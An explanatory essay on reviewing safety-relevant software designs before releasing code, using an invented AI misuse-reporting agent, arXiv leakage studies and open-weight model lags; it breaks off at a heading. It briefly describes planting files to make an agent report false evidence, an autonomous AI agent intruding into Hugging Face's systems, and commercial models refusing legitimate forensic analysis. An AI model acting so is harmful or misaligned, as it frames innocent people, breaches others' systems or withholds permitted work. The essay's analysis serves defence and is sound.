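# Publishing a design before its code: expert review of safety-relevant software before release

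## What is published, what is held back, and why release cannot be undone

Most software reaches the public as working code with a description. When a program could hurt people, some developers first publish only a description of what it will do and how, and ask experts to look for ways it could fail or cause harm. They decide whether to release a working version after that review. Cryptographers, security researchers and biologists each developed parts of this practice, and AI companies face a similar choice whenever they decide how to make a new model available.

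The practice concerns safety-relevant systems, meaning software whose operation or failure directly affects whether people are harmed, such as the controller of an insulin pump or a filter that screens orders for synthetic DNA. A system's design describes what it does and how, in enough detail for someone to criticise, but without runnable code. In an adversarial review, examiners try to make the system fail or cause harm. They work from a threat model, a written statement of who might cause harm, by what means, and what the system must withstand. All of this happens before release because release is often irreversible, leaving copies that the developer can neither withdraw nor correct.

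### An invented example: the reporting tool

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, reading files and mail, running commands and using websites. Software could let such an agent alert outside authorities to suspected serious misuse. It is easy to see why people would want this, because if someone uses an agent to order the ingredients of a poison, the record of that session may be the earliest sign of the crime.

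A competent programmer could build a first version in an afternoon. A detector (an AI model with a suitable instruction) checks each session for serious misuse. If it finds any, the program mails the transcript to the police. This is a naive implementation, meaning a working version without the safeguards that hard cases need.

Suppose the agent handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 involve real misuse. The detector catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent sessions. It sends 0.9 × 100 = 90 true reports and 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false reports about innocent people. Roughly one report in 112 is true.

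The problem is the base rate, since only one session in 100,000 is a real case. A detector that caught every real case would add ten true reports and remove no false ones. For half the reports to be true, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall about 111-fold, to one innocent session in 111,000. A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 true reports and about 10 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. But independence is hard to achieve, because a novelist researching a poisoning, for example, will probably look suspicious to both checks for the same reason. A human reviewer could help, but at ten minutes per report the work would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a working year.

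So far nobody has tried to fool the detector. Someone who can send the agent a file by e-mail or put one in a shared folder needs only that file to plant false evidence that the agent's user is planning an attack, which the tool can then report. Even a correct report may leak private data, since a raw transcript can contain medical details, passwords and the names of uninvolved people.

An expert can find every one of these faults without running any code, which is much of the case for showing people the design first. An expert can do the arithmetic from a page of description and two estimated error rates, and a suspicious reader can spot the forgery.

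### What a developer can publish

"Publishing the system" can mean several things, and they differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| What the developer publishes | In the case of the reporting tool | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can the developer correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea: the bare thought that such a thing is possible | "An agent could report misuse" | No. Readers remember it | Only by persuading people |
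| Design: what the system does and how | Who receives reports, what evidence suffices, where a person checks | Only from servers that honour the request; readers keep their copies | Yes, in a new version; the old one still circulates |
| Specification: the exact rules a program must follow | Report format, thresholds, order of steps | As with the design | Yes, but programs built to the old rules keep following them |
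| Test data: sample inputs with the right answers | Sessions with the labels "misuse" or "innocent" | No, once someone has downloaded it | A new set can replace it; private details in the old set stay exposed |
| Code: the program itself | The software that reads sessions and sends reports | No, once someone has copied it | Only for users who install the fix |
| Model weights: the learned numbers of an AI model | The trained detector | No, once someone has copied them | Only for users who switch to the new weights |
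| Hosted service: use of a system that runs on the developer's machines | An account through which agents file reports | Yes. The developer switches it off | Yes, for all users at once, though reports already sent stay sent |

A developer can stop or repair software that runs on her own machines, but she needs other people's cooperation to do so anywhere else. The items in the upper rows are also less dangerous because someone still has to turn them into a program. The need for that work gives less protection for a full specification than for an idea, and it has given less protection since AI systems learned to write code.

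Much of the argument about openness in AI concerns model weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, have been published by the developer so that anyone can run and alter it. Users need no account with the developer and no connection to it, so the developer cannot cut off their access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists the accessibility of open-weight AI among the factors that raise the risk of terrorists building weapons of mass destruction or attacking infrastructure, and it recommends that states guard the weights of the most advanced systems. The strength of this argument against a particular release depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people could already do without it.

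A developer can also choose an option between keeping a system secret and releasing it to the public. Under controlled access, the developer lets only named people use or inspect the system, on agreed terms. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, deciding on each step based on what was learned from the last.

### Why copies persist

Every download is a copy. Some servers, called mirrors, duplicate someone else's collection, often as insurance against loss. Programmers also copy a project's code and develop it separately, which is called forking, and deleting the original does not affect the forks.

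Old versions can stay in use after a fix is published. Suppose the developer of the reporting tool learns that version 1.0 attaches whole transcripts to its reports, and publishes version 1.1, which sends a short summary instead. A company that built 1.0 into its own product will keep sending transcripts until someone there notices and updates. A fork whose maintainer has lost interest may never get the fix. The developer may also be unable to forbid use of the old version, because the Apache 2.0 licence, common for both code and weights, grants its permissions irrevocably to users who follow its terms.

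Researchers have measured this in scientific papers, the usual way to publish a design. arXiv is the largest repository of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Most authors upload theirs in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and arXiv publishes the source files alongside the PDF. Those files may contain material that doesn't appear in the PDF, such as deleted paragraphs, notes between authors or stray program code. A developer who posts a design there but means to hold back the code can therefore publish the code by accident.

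*Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller et al., 2026) examined all 2.7 million arXiv submissions with source files up to the end of 2025. In 88% of them, it found hidden material that was specific to the submission and so had probably come from its authors. Much of it was harmless, such as file dates. But 74 submissions contained complete Git repositories, which hold a project's files and their full edit history, and about 0.2% contained Python code that the paper did not need. Security researchers left more behind than other computer scientists. The problem had drawn wider attention in 2023, when readers of a paper on OpenAI's model GPT-4 found remarks on the model's toxicity that its authors had left out of the PDF but not removed from the source.

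Few authors mean to publish all their source files. In *X-raying the arXiv*, Apruzzese and Fass (2026) studied about 600,000 submissions from 2015 to 2025 and judged 27% of the uploaded data unnecessary for producing the papers. They sent 161 e-mails about submissions whose files seemed to reveal something sensitive. Of the 35 people who answered, 27 had not intended to publish all their source files, and two had. People with something to regret may have been more likely to answer, but the imbalance is large.

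An author can delete a submission until arXiv announces it. After that, according to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*, it cannot be completely removed. Withdrawing it creates a new version with a notice and a reason, but the PDF and source of earlier versions remain available for download. In *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv says it regards each public version as a permanent part of the scientific record, useful for peer review and for establishing who had an idea first. This also helps reviewers of a safety design, because the developer cannot quietly change earlier claims.

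In November 2025 Pennekamp and colleagues wrote to 2,660 authors of 1,141 affected papers. By March 2026 they had found 18 submissions with updated files, and in each case the old files were still public. Seven authors reported that they had uploaded a clean version, unaware that the earlier one would remain available. Apruzzese and Fass, who study arXiv, made the same mistake when they told authors that new source files would overwrite the old. They may have been misled by arXiv's bulk copy on Amazon's servers, which they used for their work and which holds only one version of each paper. A developer in a hurry can misread arXiv's rules too.

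Other repositories have different rules on removal. bioRxiv and its medical sister server, medRxiv, remove posted articles only in extraordinary circumstances, according to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023). SSRN, a repository run by the publisher Elsevier, lets authors remove their papers, and its support staff describe how in *How do I remove my paper from SSRN?*. *Withdrawing a Preprint* explains that OSF, a platform for research projects, removes a withdrawn preprint's content but keeps the title, the authors' names and any reason they gave. A developer who is unsure of her design might sensibly prefer SSRN or OSF, but she would gain only a little, because a repository can delete only its own copies. arXiv does remove source files in extreme cases, by a route it does not document, but the Internet Archive holds a bulk collection of them, and so does anyone who downloaded the Amazon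 copy. Withdrawal can even lead to more copying, as when Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers into a dataset for studying retractions.

A follow-up paper, *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026), calls the result "effective immutability" and sorts leaked material by what its owner can still do about it. If the files link to an online document, the owner can close the document. She can also cancel a leaked password, though the string stays in the archive. She can do nothing about text that is sensitive in itself. Code belongs in the same category as that text, because once it is out, no change on the developer's side stops it from working.

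However, files can stay public permanently without anyone looking at them. Pennekamp and colleagues also planted web addresses in the source files of a harmless submission in May 2025. Nearly a year later, they had recorded visits only to addresses that also appeared in the PDF. One paper is weak evidence, and a published search program could quickly change this. Both teams recognized that risk and held code back. Apruzzese and Fass give their extraction tool only to people with a reputable background who ask for it. Pennekamp and colleagues released their aggregate results and a program that cleans source files before upload, but kept the analysis code private. Both teams faced, on a small scale, the same decision as the developer of the reporting tool.

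### Three older practices

Designers of ciphers, which scramble messages, have long published their work and invited others to attack it, because review by the designers alone is a weak test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose the Advanced Encryption Standard this way between 1997 and 2000, with outside cryptographers publicly trying to break the candidates. The practice is based on Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. The reporting tool has no such key, so the practice only partly applies to it.

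Security researchers contributed the practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and tells the public after a fix or a deadline. This depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw and get the fix to users, and that ability is lost once copies of the software have spread widely.

Biologists have faced this problem with dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also be used to cause serious harm. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams to leave methods out of their papers on bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The board reversed its advice the next year, and both papers appeared in full.

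By 2018 computer scientists were debating what to borrow from such fields. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University said researchers should publish potentially harmful work along with a discussion of what might limit the harm. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security favored withholding such work in rare cases. Axios also described a compromise in which researchers publish their results but withhold code or training data that others could easily use to cause harm.

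Scharre's example of a finding to suppress was one that is hard to discover and easy to reproduce. The reporting tool is easy to reproduce, but anyone can think of it, so keeping the idea secret would achieve very little. The safeguards are the hard part, and a developer who publishes the design but holds back the code mostly gains time to get them right.

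## Deciding whether to hold the code back

The time gained by holding code back is useful only if the developer learns something during it and can still change her plans. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to develop wild land worked out what such time is worth. An owner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but she cannot get the same forest back once she has cleared it.

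### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in another paper of the same year, showed that waiting has a value of its own when an action is irreversible, its results are uncertain and time will make them clearer. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. The decision maker can develop the land in the first period or leave it alone. By the start of the second, she knows what each choice is worth. If she ignores the coming information, she compares two averages and takes the higher. If she waits, she can take whichever choice turns out better. The value of waiting is the difference:

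E[max(act, don't act)] − max(E[act], E[don't act])

Here E is the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The difference is never negative, because a choice made with the facts is at least as good as one made without them. Economists call this difference quasi-option value, or option value, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk.

Suppose the reporting tool does 10 units of good (the units are arbitrary) and has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would do 40 units of harm. Releasing a sound tool is then worth 10 units, releasing a flawed one −30, and releasing nothing 0. A developer who must decide today would release the tool, because she expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 units from doing so. If she could first find out whether the tool was flawed, without losing anything by waiting, she would release it only if it was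 sound. She would then expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 units, so waiting is worth 6 units to her.

An irreversible action can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting now, and that the reduced benefit may still exceed the cost. They also warn against adding option value as a separate benefit, since an analysis that allows for learning already includes it. Arrow and Fisher's result is firmest for all-or-nothing choices. It can fail when the decision maker chooses how much to commit, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists had recognised.

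### A review that costs something and misses something

Real reviewers take time and overlook things. Suppose that the delay costs 1 unit, that reviewers find a serious flaw 70% of the time, and that repairing it costs 1. If the developer cannot recall the code, the two choices are worth:

- Release now: 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2
- Review first: 10 − 1 − (0.2 × 0.7 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.3 × 40) = 6.46

The second line includes the losses from the delay, from the repair if reviewers find a flaw, and from the harm if they miss one. The review is well worth having, and it remains worthwhile as long as reviewers catch the flaw more than about 13% of the time. With reviewers who catch it 70% of the time, the review is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above roughly 4%, or if the loss from the delay is below 5.46 units, which is more than half of all the good the tool will ever do.

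Now suppose the developer runs the tool on her own servers and can switch it off. A flaw does 4 units of harm before she notices it, and she then spends 1 unit on the repair. Releasing now is worth 10 − 0.2 × (4 + 1) = 9, and reviewing first is worth 10 − 1 − 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.3 × (4 + 1) = 8.56.

| | Release now | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cannot recall the tool | 2 | 6.46 |
| Developer can recall the tool | 9.0 | 8.56 |

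For the hosted tool, the answer reverses, and better reviewers would not change that. Even perfect reviewers would raise the review's value only to 8.8, because the flaws they prevent would have been easy to fix anyway. But if a flaw does more than about 7 units of damage before the developer can recall the hosted tool, she should review it first as well.

All of these numbers are invented, and the figure for harm deserves the most suspicion. If the release is irreversible, the review is no longer worthwhile when a serious flaw does less than about 8 units of harm, rather than the assumed 40. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that allowing for option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly.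 A developer likewise gains more from estimating the harm carefully than from refining the argument about option value.

### Learning without releasing

The OECD chapter says that a person gains nothing by waiting when more information cannot reduce their ignorance. It adds that delay can itself do irreversible damage, and gives climate change as an example.

In some cases, people can learn what they need to know only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. When information comes only from development, the case for some development is stronger.

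Some questions about the reporting tool can't be answered without running it. Reviewers cannot tell from the design how often the detector misreads real sessions, or what a police force would do with a steady supply of reports from a machine.

But the developer can run the detector without releasing it, by trying it on sessions from users who have agreed to this and sending the reports to a colleague instead of the police. Fisher and Hanemann give much the same reply about land, arguing that people usually learn about environmental costs from research, which they can do without developing anything. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, likewise treats a pilot as a limited expense from which the company learns something while leaving the larger decision open.

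That paper also repeats a warning from earlier work by Adner and Levinthal that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if the decision maker has a credible right to choose later, a limit on her losses, and a real decision to make at the end. A developer who has already promised to release the code on the first of the month, whatever the reviewers find, accepts the drawbacks of the delay without gaining an option.

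### Harm that would happen anyway

So far the calculation has counted all 40 units of harm against the developer, but it should count only the marginal risk of her release, meaning the harm the release adds. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) credits Kapoor and colleagues with making this argument about open models, and mathematically models one part of it, how much withholding delays different groups.

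For the reporting tool, a review prevents 0.2 × 0.7 × 40 = 5.6 units of expected harm and loses 1.14 units to delay and repairs. The review prevents nothing if someone else publishes an equally flawed tool during the wait and it does the same damage, but the developer should still hold the code back unless the chance of this is above about 80%. If a rival's release is equally likely in any week, which is how Commey models the arrival of substitutes, a three-month review is worthwhile unless a rival would appear within two months on average.

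Two months is plausible for the naive version, since a programmer can write it in an afternoon. But a stranger's script with a dozen users is a poor substitute for a package from a known developer that companies build into their products. The marginal harm of a release depends on both who would use it and whether something similar exists.

Where a system needs a powerful AI model, the wait for a substitute is easier to estimate, because several groups measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, compared models on hacking and computer defence and found that the best open one, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed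 models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests, as reported by Commey.

The current lag is therefore somewhere between three and seven months, shorter than the 264 days for which OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model in 2019. If the reason for withholding code is that nobody else has the capability, that reason will probably stop being true within a year. It can justify a review that takes weeks, but an indefinite hold needs another reason.

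But the measurements compare test scores at release dates, so they leave out any time that a closed model spent in use inside its company. They also give little information about who can run the open model. The maker of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for it, which is more than most hospitals or criminals could run. But an open model can also be cheaper to use than a closed one. The institute estimated that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

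A developer who withholds something also cannot control what others do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that a company can freely publish the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release, and that when many developers decide separately, the least cautious one determines the release date.

### Who has to wait

Withholding delays some groups more than others. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or switch to a foreign model, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software usually cannot. In Commey's model, if a release would give everyone one unit of capability, the amount it adds for a group after a year equals the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute by then.

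In the model's baseline, capable attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the code, and defenders take about 1.43. After one year, a release has added 0.39 units for attackers and 0.50 for defenders, so withholding the code sets defenders back more than attackers. The result reverses when attackers are slow and defenders quick, and a release can then add 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders. Casual wrongdoers, who have no other source, gain almost the whole unit in either case.

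Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with built-in safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31.3%, keeping the model under controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The safeguards deter some casual misuse, even though capable attackers can remove them.

Those percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they should not be read as odds. Controlled access won 7.7% of the time with a narrower set of ranges and 32.3% with a wider one. It is more useful to know that controlled access did best where casual misuse was severe and capable attackers were slow to find alternatives. The reporting tool fits the first condition, since anyone with a grudge and an e-mail account could try to frame a colleague, but it fits the second poorly.

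### The good that a delay forgoes

Each month of review also delays the tool's reports of real poisoners. In the example, this delay is a loss of 1 unit, but for some systems the loss is much larger. There is little evidence on the value of openness. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models, and inferred a benefit from related figures, such as an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

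In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Commey, the company's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused, apparently because the real attack commands looked like a request to attack someone. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. If nobody had published such a model, the defenders would have worked more slowly.

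A developer's own view of these trade-offs may not be reliable. Commey observes that a company selling access to a closed model profits from keeping it closed whether or not this makes anyone safer. A company can also release too freely if openness attracts users while strangers bear the harm. In both cases, the company can sincerely believe it is acting for the public good.

### Harm before any release

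The same intrusion shows that a system can hurt outsiders even when it is held back from release. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver was an internal research model, whose hacking ability the company was testing with reduced safeguards. Commey cautions that the incident doesn't show that a public release would have prevented the attack.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had made the general argument in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that thieves can steal the weights, employees can secretly misuse the model, and the model itself can pursue goals that nobody gave it. Tests before public release do little to prevent any of this if the company has already been using the model for months. METR still considers such tests necessary, but wants companies to run them earlier, secure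 their weights before building stronger models, and monitor what happens internally.

According to a footnote in the METR piece, a company can end the risks of using a model internally or on a public service by stopping that use. But once the company has trained the model, it has something worth stealing, and halting the training doesn't change this. The first step that is hard to reverse may therefore come well before the release.

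The danger of theft is smaller for the reporting tool, but real. During the review, the unreleased code is on someone's laptop, perhaps alongside private test sessions, and a thief could study the detector to learn what it misses. In the worked example, a 5% chance that someone steals and spreads the flawed version before the repair adds at most 0.05 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.4 units of expected harm, far too little to change the decision. The developer could do much more harm by switching the tool on for her own users before the review is finished.

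### Samaritans Radar and The DAO

Two launches from the last decade illustrate reversibility, because only one of the developers could withdraw its software. In both cases, critics found serious faults by reading how the system worked.

Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched a free service called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014 to help people notice when their friends needed support. It e-mailed users whenever someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase that suggested distress, such as "hate myself". It monitored those people without telling them or asking for their consent. The service worked much like the reporting tool.

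Critics, many of whom had experienced mental illness themselves, objected within hours. They pointed out that a stalker or a bully could sign up as easily as a friend, and would then get a message whenever the victim was most vulnerable. Some people said they would stop talking about their illness on Twitter. The charity at first defended the service and offered a way to opt out, then suspended it on 7 November, nine days after launch. It closed the service for good in March 2015.

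Samaritans could do this because it controlled the service. But it could not take back the e-mails already sent or restore people's sense that they could speak freely. By the calculation above, a hosted service with a small flaw can launch without a review. Radar's flaw was probably too large for that, since a single alert to the wrong person could do lasting harm. A few critics with a one-page description could have found the flaw before the launch with almost no effort.

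The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers). Investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to fund. Nobody could patch the program on their own authority. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (Hacking Distributed, 27 May 2016) put the fund's holdings at 11.5 million ether, worth $150 million. It asked the fund's curators, who decided which proposals could receive money, to stop approving proposals until the rules were fixed.

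It listed seven concerns, mostly about voting and leaving. An investor who voted against a bad proposal could not withdraw until the vote was over, so it was safer to leave at once than to vote no. Anyone who left had to move their money into a new sub-fund, and an attacker could follow them there and block the exit by holding 53% of the sub-fund. These are design faults, but the critics found them only after investors had paid in.

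The attack on the fund used a different bug. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares it to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting the amount, so a customer can keep withdrawing. People had known about this kind of bug for some time, and on 12 June an executive of the company behind The DAO announced that it put no funds at risk, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons from the downfall of a $150M crowdfunded experiment in decentralized governance*. On 17 June, an attacker used it to drain about $60 million.

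Sirer, who co-wrote the call, recalls that the attacker exploited some of the flaws he and his co-authors had warned about, but the published call doesn't mention the repeated withdrawals used in the theft. A halt to new projects might not have stopped the theft either, because the attacker used the function for leaving the fund. The experts were right that the fund was unsafe but missed how it would fail, so the case is weaker evidence for expert review than people sometimes claim.

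One of their proposed repairs, instant withdrawals, might have made things worse, because the stolen ether landed in a sub-fund whose waiting period kept the attacker from spending it for several weeks. The Ethereum community used those weeks to argue about what to do, and on 20 July 2016 most of it adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the money. Some users refused because they thought nobody should rewrite the record, and carried on with the old version. Ethereum has been two currencies ever since, although Sirer puts the value of the old one at far less than 1% of the new.

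The DAO's investors got their money back because every copy of the program depended on one shared ledger, and most of the people who ran that ledger agreed to change it. Copies of the reporting tool would not depend on a shared ledger, so a developer who published its code could not undo the harm from a flaw in this way.

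## Deciding how much of the design to publish

A developer who withholds her code still has to decide how much of the design to publish. Experts need enough detail to find flaws, but too much may make it easier for someone else to build a dangerous version. She first has to ask whether knowing the idea alone would enable harm, because if it would, even a summary is unsafe to publish.

### Bird flu and gene drives

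In December 2011, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions of two bird-flu papers without the methods. The papers came from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

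The board feared that someone would use the papers to start a pandemic, and it thought publishing only the conclusions would be enough to warn governments that the virus could adapt to mammals. Scientists who wanted the papers published in full replied that people who monitor infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for, and that nobody could check or build on the results without the methods. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 agreed with these scientists. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the missing parts to researchers and health agencies with a good reason to see them. In March the board read revised versions, which made clear, among other things, that Fouchier's ferrets had not died when they caught the virus through the air. It then voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing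 Fouchier's.

By the time the board gave its first advice, the experiments were over, the journals had the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his result at a conference. It was too late to conceal that such a virus was possible, which is useful knowledge to anyone hoping to make one. The plan to cut the methods also suffered because there was nowhere safe to send them. A developer who plans to withhold parts of her design should arrange who will see them before she announces that they exist.

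Two years later, another group of biologists published much earlier in their work. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it does the animals no good. In July 2014 Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard, and three colleagues explained in the journal *eLife* how to build one with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, though they had not built one themselves. A drive that escaped could affect people who had never agreed to it, and they could object in time only if they heard about the plan first. The paper also proposed safeguards, including a second drive that would overwrite the first.

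Eight months later Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier in San Diego, working independently, reported a similar system in fruit flies, so Esvelt would have delayed the technique very little by staying silent. Publishing early did give researchers time to talk, and in August 2015 Gantz, Bier, Esvelt and many others jointly recommended laboratory precautions. But in 2017, three years after the proposal appeared, Esvelt and Neil Gemmell wrote that it had been a mistake to suggest the basic kind of drive for conservation, because it would probably spread far beyond the place where anyone wanted it.

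The flu methods were hard to work out, and they would have been dangerous even if followed carefully. A gene drive was a fairly obvious next step for CRISPR specialists, and much of the danger came from building one carelessly. The reporting tool is much more like the gene drive. A developer whose idea is more like the flu work should not publish a design at all. She can show it privately to a few people who can judge it, and accept that they will miss problems a larger group would have found.

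### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for openness

Auguste Kerckhoffs set out his principle, that only the key should need to stay secret, in an 1883 essay on military ciphers. The reason is that many people have to use an army's cipher, so the enemy will sooner or later learn how it works, and an army can replace a key much more easily than a whole system.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition. They concede that hiding a system can help, because attackers must first work out how it operates, but they object to relying on secrecy. Anyone who finds a hidden flaw can still exploit it, and a developer who hides her work loses the outsiders who would have told her about the flaw.

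The main example is the publication of supposedly anonymous records, such as the viewing histories of Netflix customers. Specialists had doubted the anonymization methods for years, but companies and agencies took the risk seriously only after researchers showed that they could identify people in the records. The researchers' openness improved practice, but nobody could take back the published data. If the data holders had published only their method and invited attacks on it, they could have learned the same thing without exposing anyone.

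Hall and colleagues also describe a problem that they think has no good parallel in computer security. Many AI systems work by optimising a measure of success. People who know the measure can game it, but reviewers need to know it to judge the system properly. The reporting tool has this problem with its thresholds. If the published design says that the tool reports anyone who asks three questions about a poison, a poisoner could avoid being reported by asking only two.

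The developer can still use Kerckhoffs's principle as a test, by assuming that the poisoner knows the number and asking what goes wrong. If the tool then catches nobody, its main defence was a secret that every company running the tool would share, and she should redesign it. If it only works a little less well, she has good reason to keep the current number private, particularly if she can change it overnight, which makes it somewhat like a key. In the design, she can explain how she chooses the thresholds, how often they change and what error rates they produce, without giving today's values.

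### Whom openness helps

Publication informs attackers as well as reviewers. In 2002 Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, asked which side gains more, and showed that under ideal conditions they gain equally. He began with a finding from the study of large programs. Testers find the common faults first and then progressively rarer ones, so reliability grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the time spent testing:

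failure rate after t hours of testing ≈ K / t

Here K depends on the quality of the original program, and lower is better. With K = 1, a program that people have tested for 1,000 hours fails about once in 1,000 hours. Anderson treated a successful attack as one kind of failure. He then supposed that faults are λ times harder to find for people who cannot see the code. If λ is 5 and the testers put in 1,000 hours, an attacker's prospects depend on who can see the code:

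- If everyone can see it, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a fault.
- If neither testers nor attackers can see it, the testers' 1,000 hours achieve only as much as 200 hours with the code. Someone with the code would then need 200 hours to find a fault, and an attacker without it needs five times as long, which is again 1,000 hours.
- If the testers can see it and attackers cannot, an attacker needs about 5,000 hours.

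The first two results are Anderson's equivalence. The third is the most interesting for a developer who has not released anything. Anderson played it down for commercial products, because tens of thousands of customers, working without the code, soon do far more testing than the maker's own staff. An unreleased tool has no customers, so its developer keeps the whole advantage while only her reviewers can see the code. By the same formula, showing the code to everyone would serve her better only if it brought in more than five times as many hours of friendly testing. This is a reason to publish the design widely, to attract critics, but give the code to a smaller group.

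Anderson later listed the conditions behind the result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The program must contain enough faults for statistics to work, the faults must be independent, testers must find them at random, and the maker must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. He compared his theorem to one in economics, which says that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise very different sums, and the economic theorem is useful because it shows where to look for the reasons.

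### A system with no users, or one that nobody can patch

A new design is unlikely to meet the first two conditions. The reporting tool has perhaps a dozen serious faults, too few for the averages to mean much, and some of them are related. For example, anyone who realises that a stranger can plant a file in a shared folder will quickly think of trying the same thing with e-mail, calendar invitations and web pages. Anderson describes the same pattern in the processors that banks use to protect the PINs of cash cards. For about 20 years few people outside the payment industry looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed the attacks, but it had also kept the makers from learning about the faults while the processors were coming into wider use.

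What testers find also depends on their motives. Paid evaluators often find far less than people with a grudge or a strong wish to get in. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to keep watching it, so they put a great deal of effort into breaking the system. Nobody has that sort of motive to attack a tool that doesn't exist yet. Anderson points out that a component is only as trustworthy as the scrutiny it actually gets, however open it is to inspection, and volunteers mostly fix what annoys them. If the developer puts a design on a website and gets no response for a month, she has learned almost nothing about its safety.

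Attackers also have an advantage when a system has many faults that each appear rarely. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million faults, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand, and the chance that the attacker's fault is among them is roughly one in a thousand.

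The last condition, that someone fixes every fault immediately, is unusually easy to meet before release. The developer can fix a design by editing a document, and nobody can exploit the fault yet because there is no software to attack. At this stage, publishing the design helps defenders more than attackers, provided that critics report what they find. An attacker who finds a fault can still keep it secret and wait for the code.

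After release, the condition fails even for ordinary products. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software on the eighth report. He also recalls giving one manufacturer nine months to repair a flaw before he published it, which the company spent arguing about which department was to blame. The problem is worse for copies that the developer cannot patch. In terms of the formula, the testing that protects them stops on the day of release, while attackers keep looking for faults. Every fault that critics publish afterwards can help an attacker but does not make the old copies any safer. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by the AI researcher Sam Marks that AI might have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, because flaws in both AI and biosecurity are hard to fix.

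The developer of a system that nobody will be able to patch should therefore be as open as she can while the system is only a design, and more careful about publishing attacks once copies are in use.

### Four levels of disclosure

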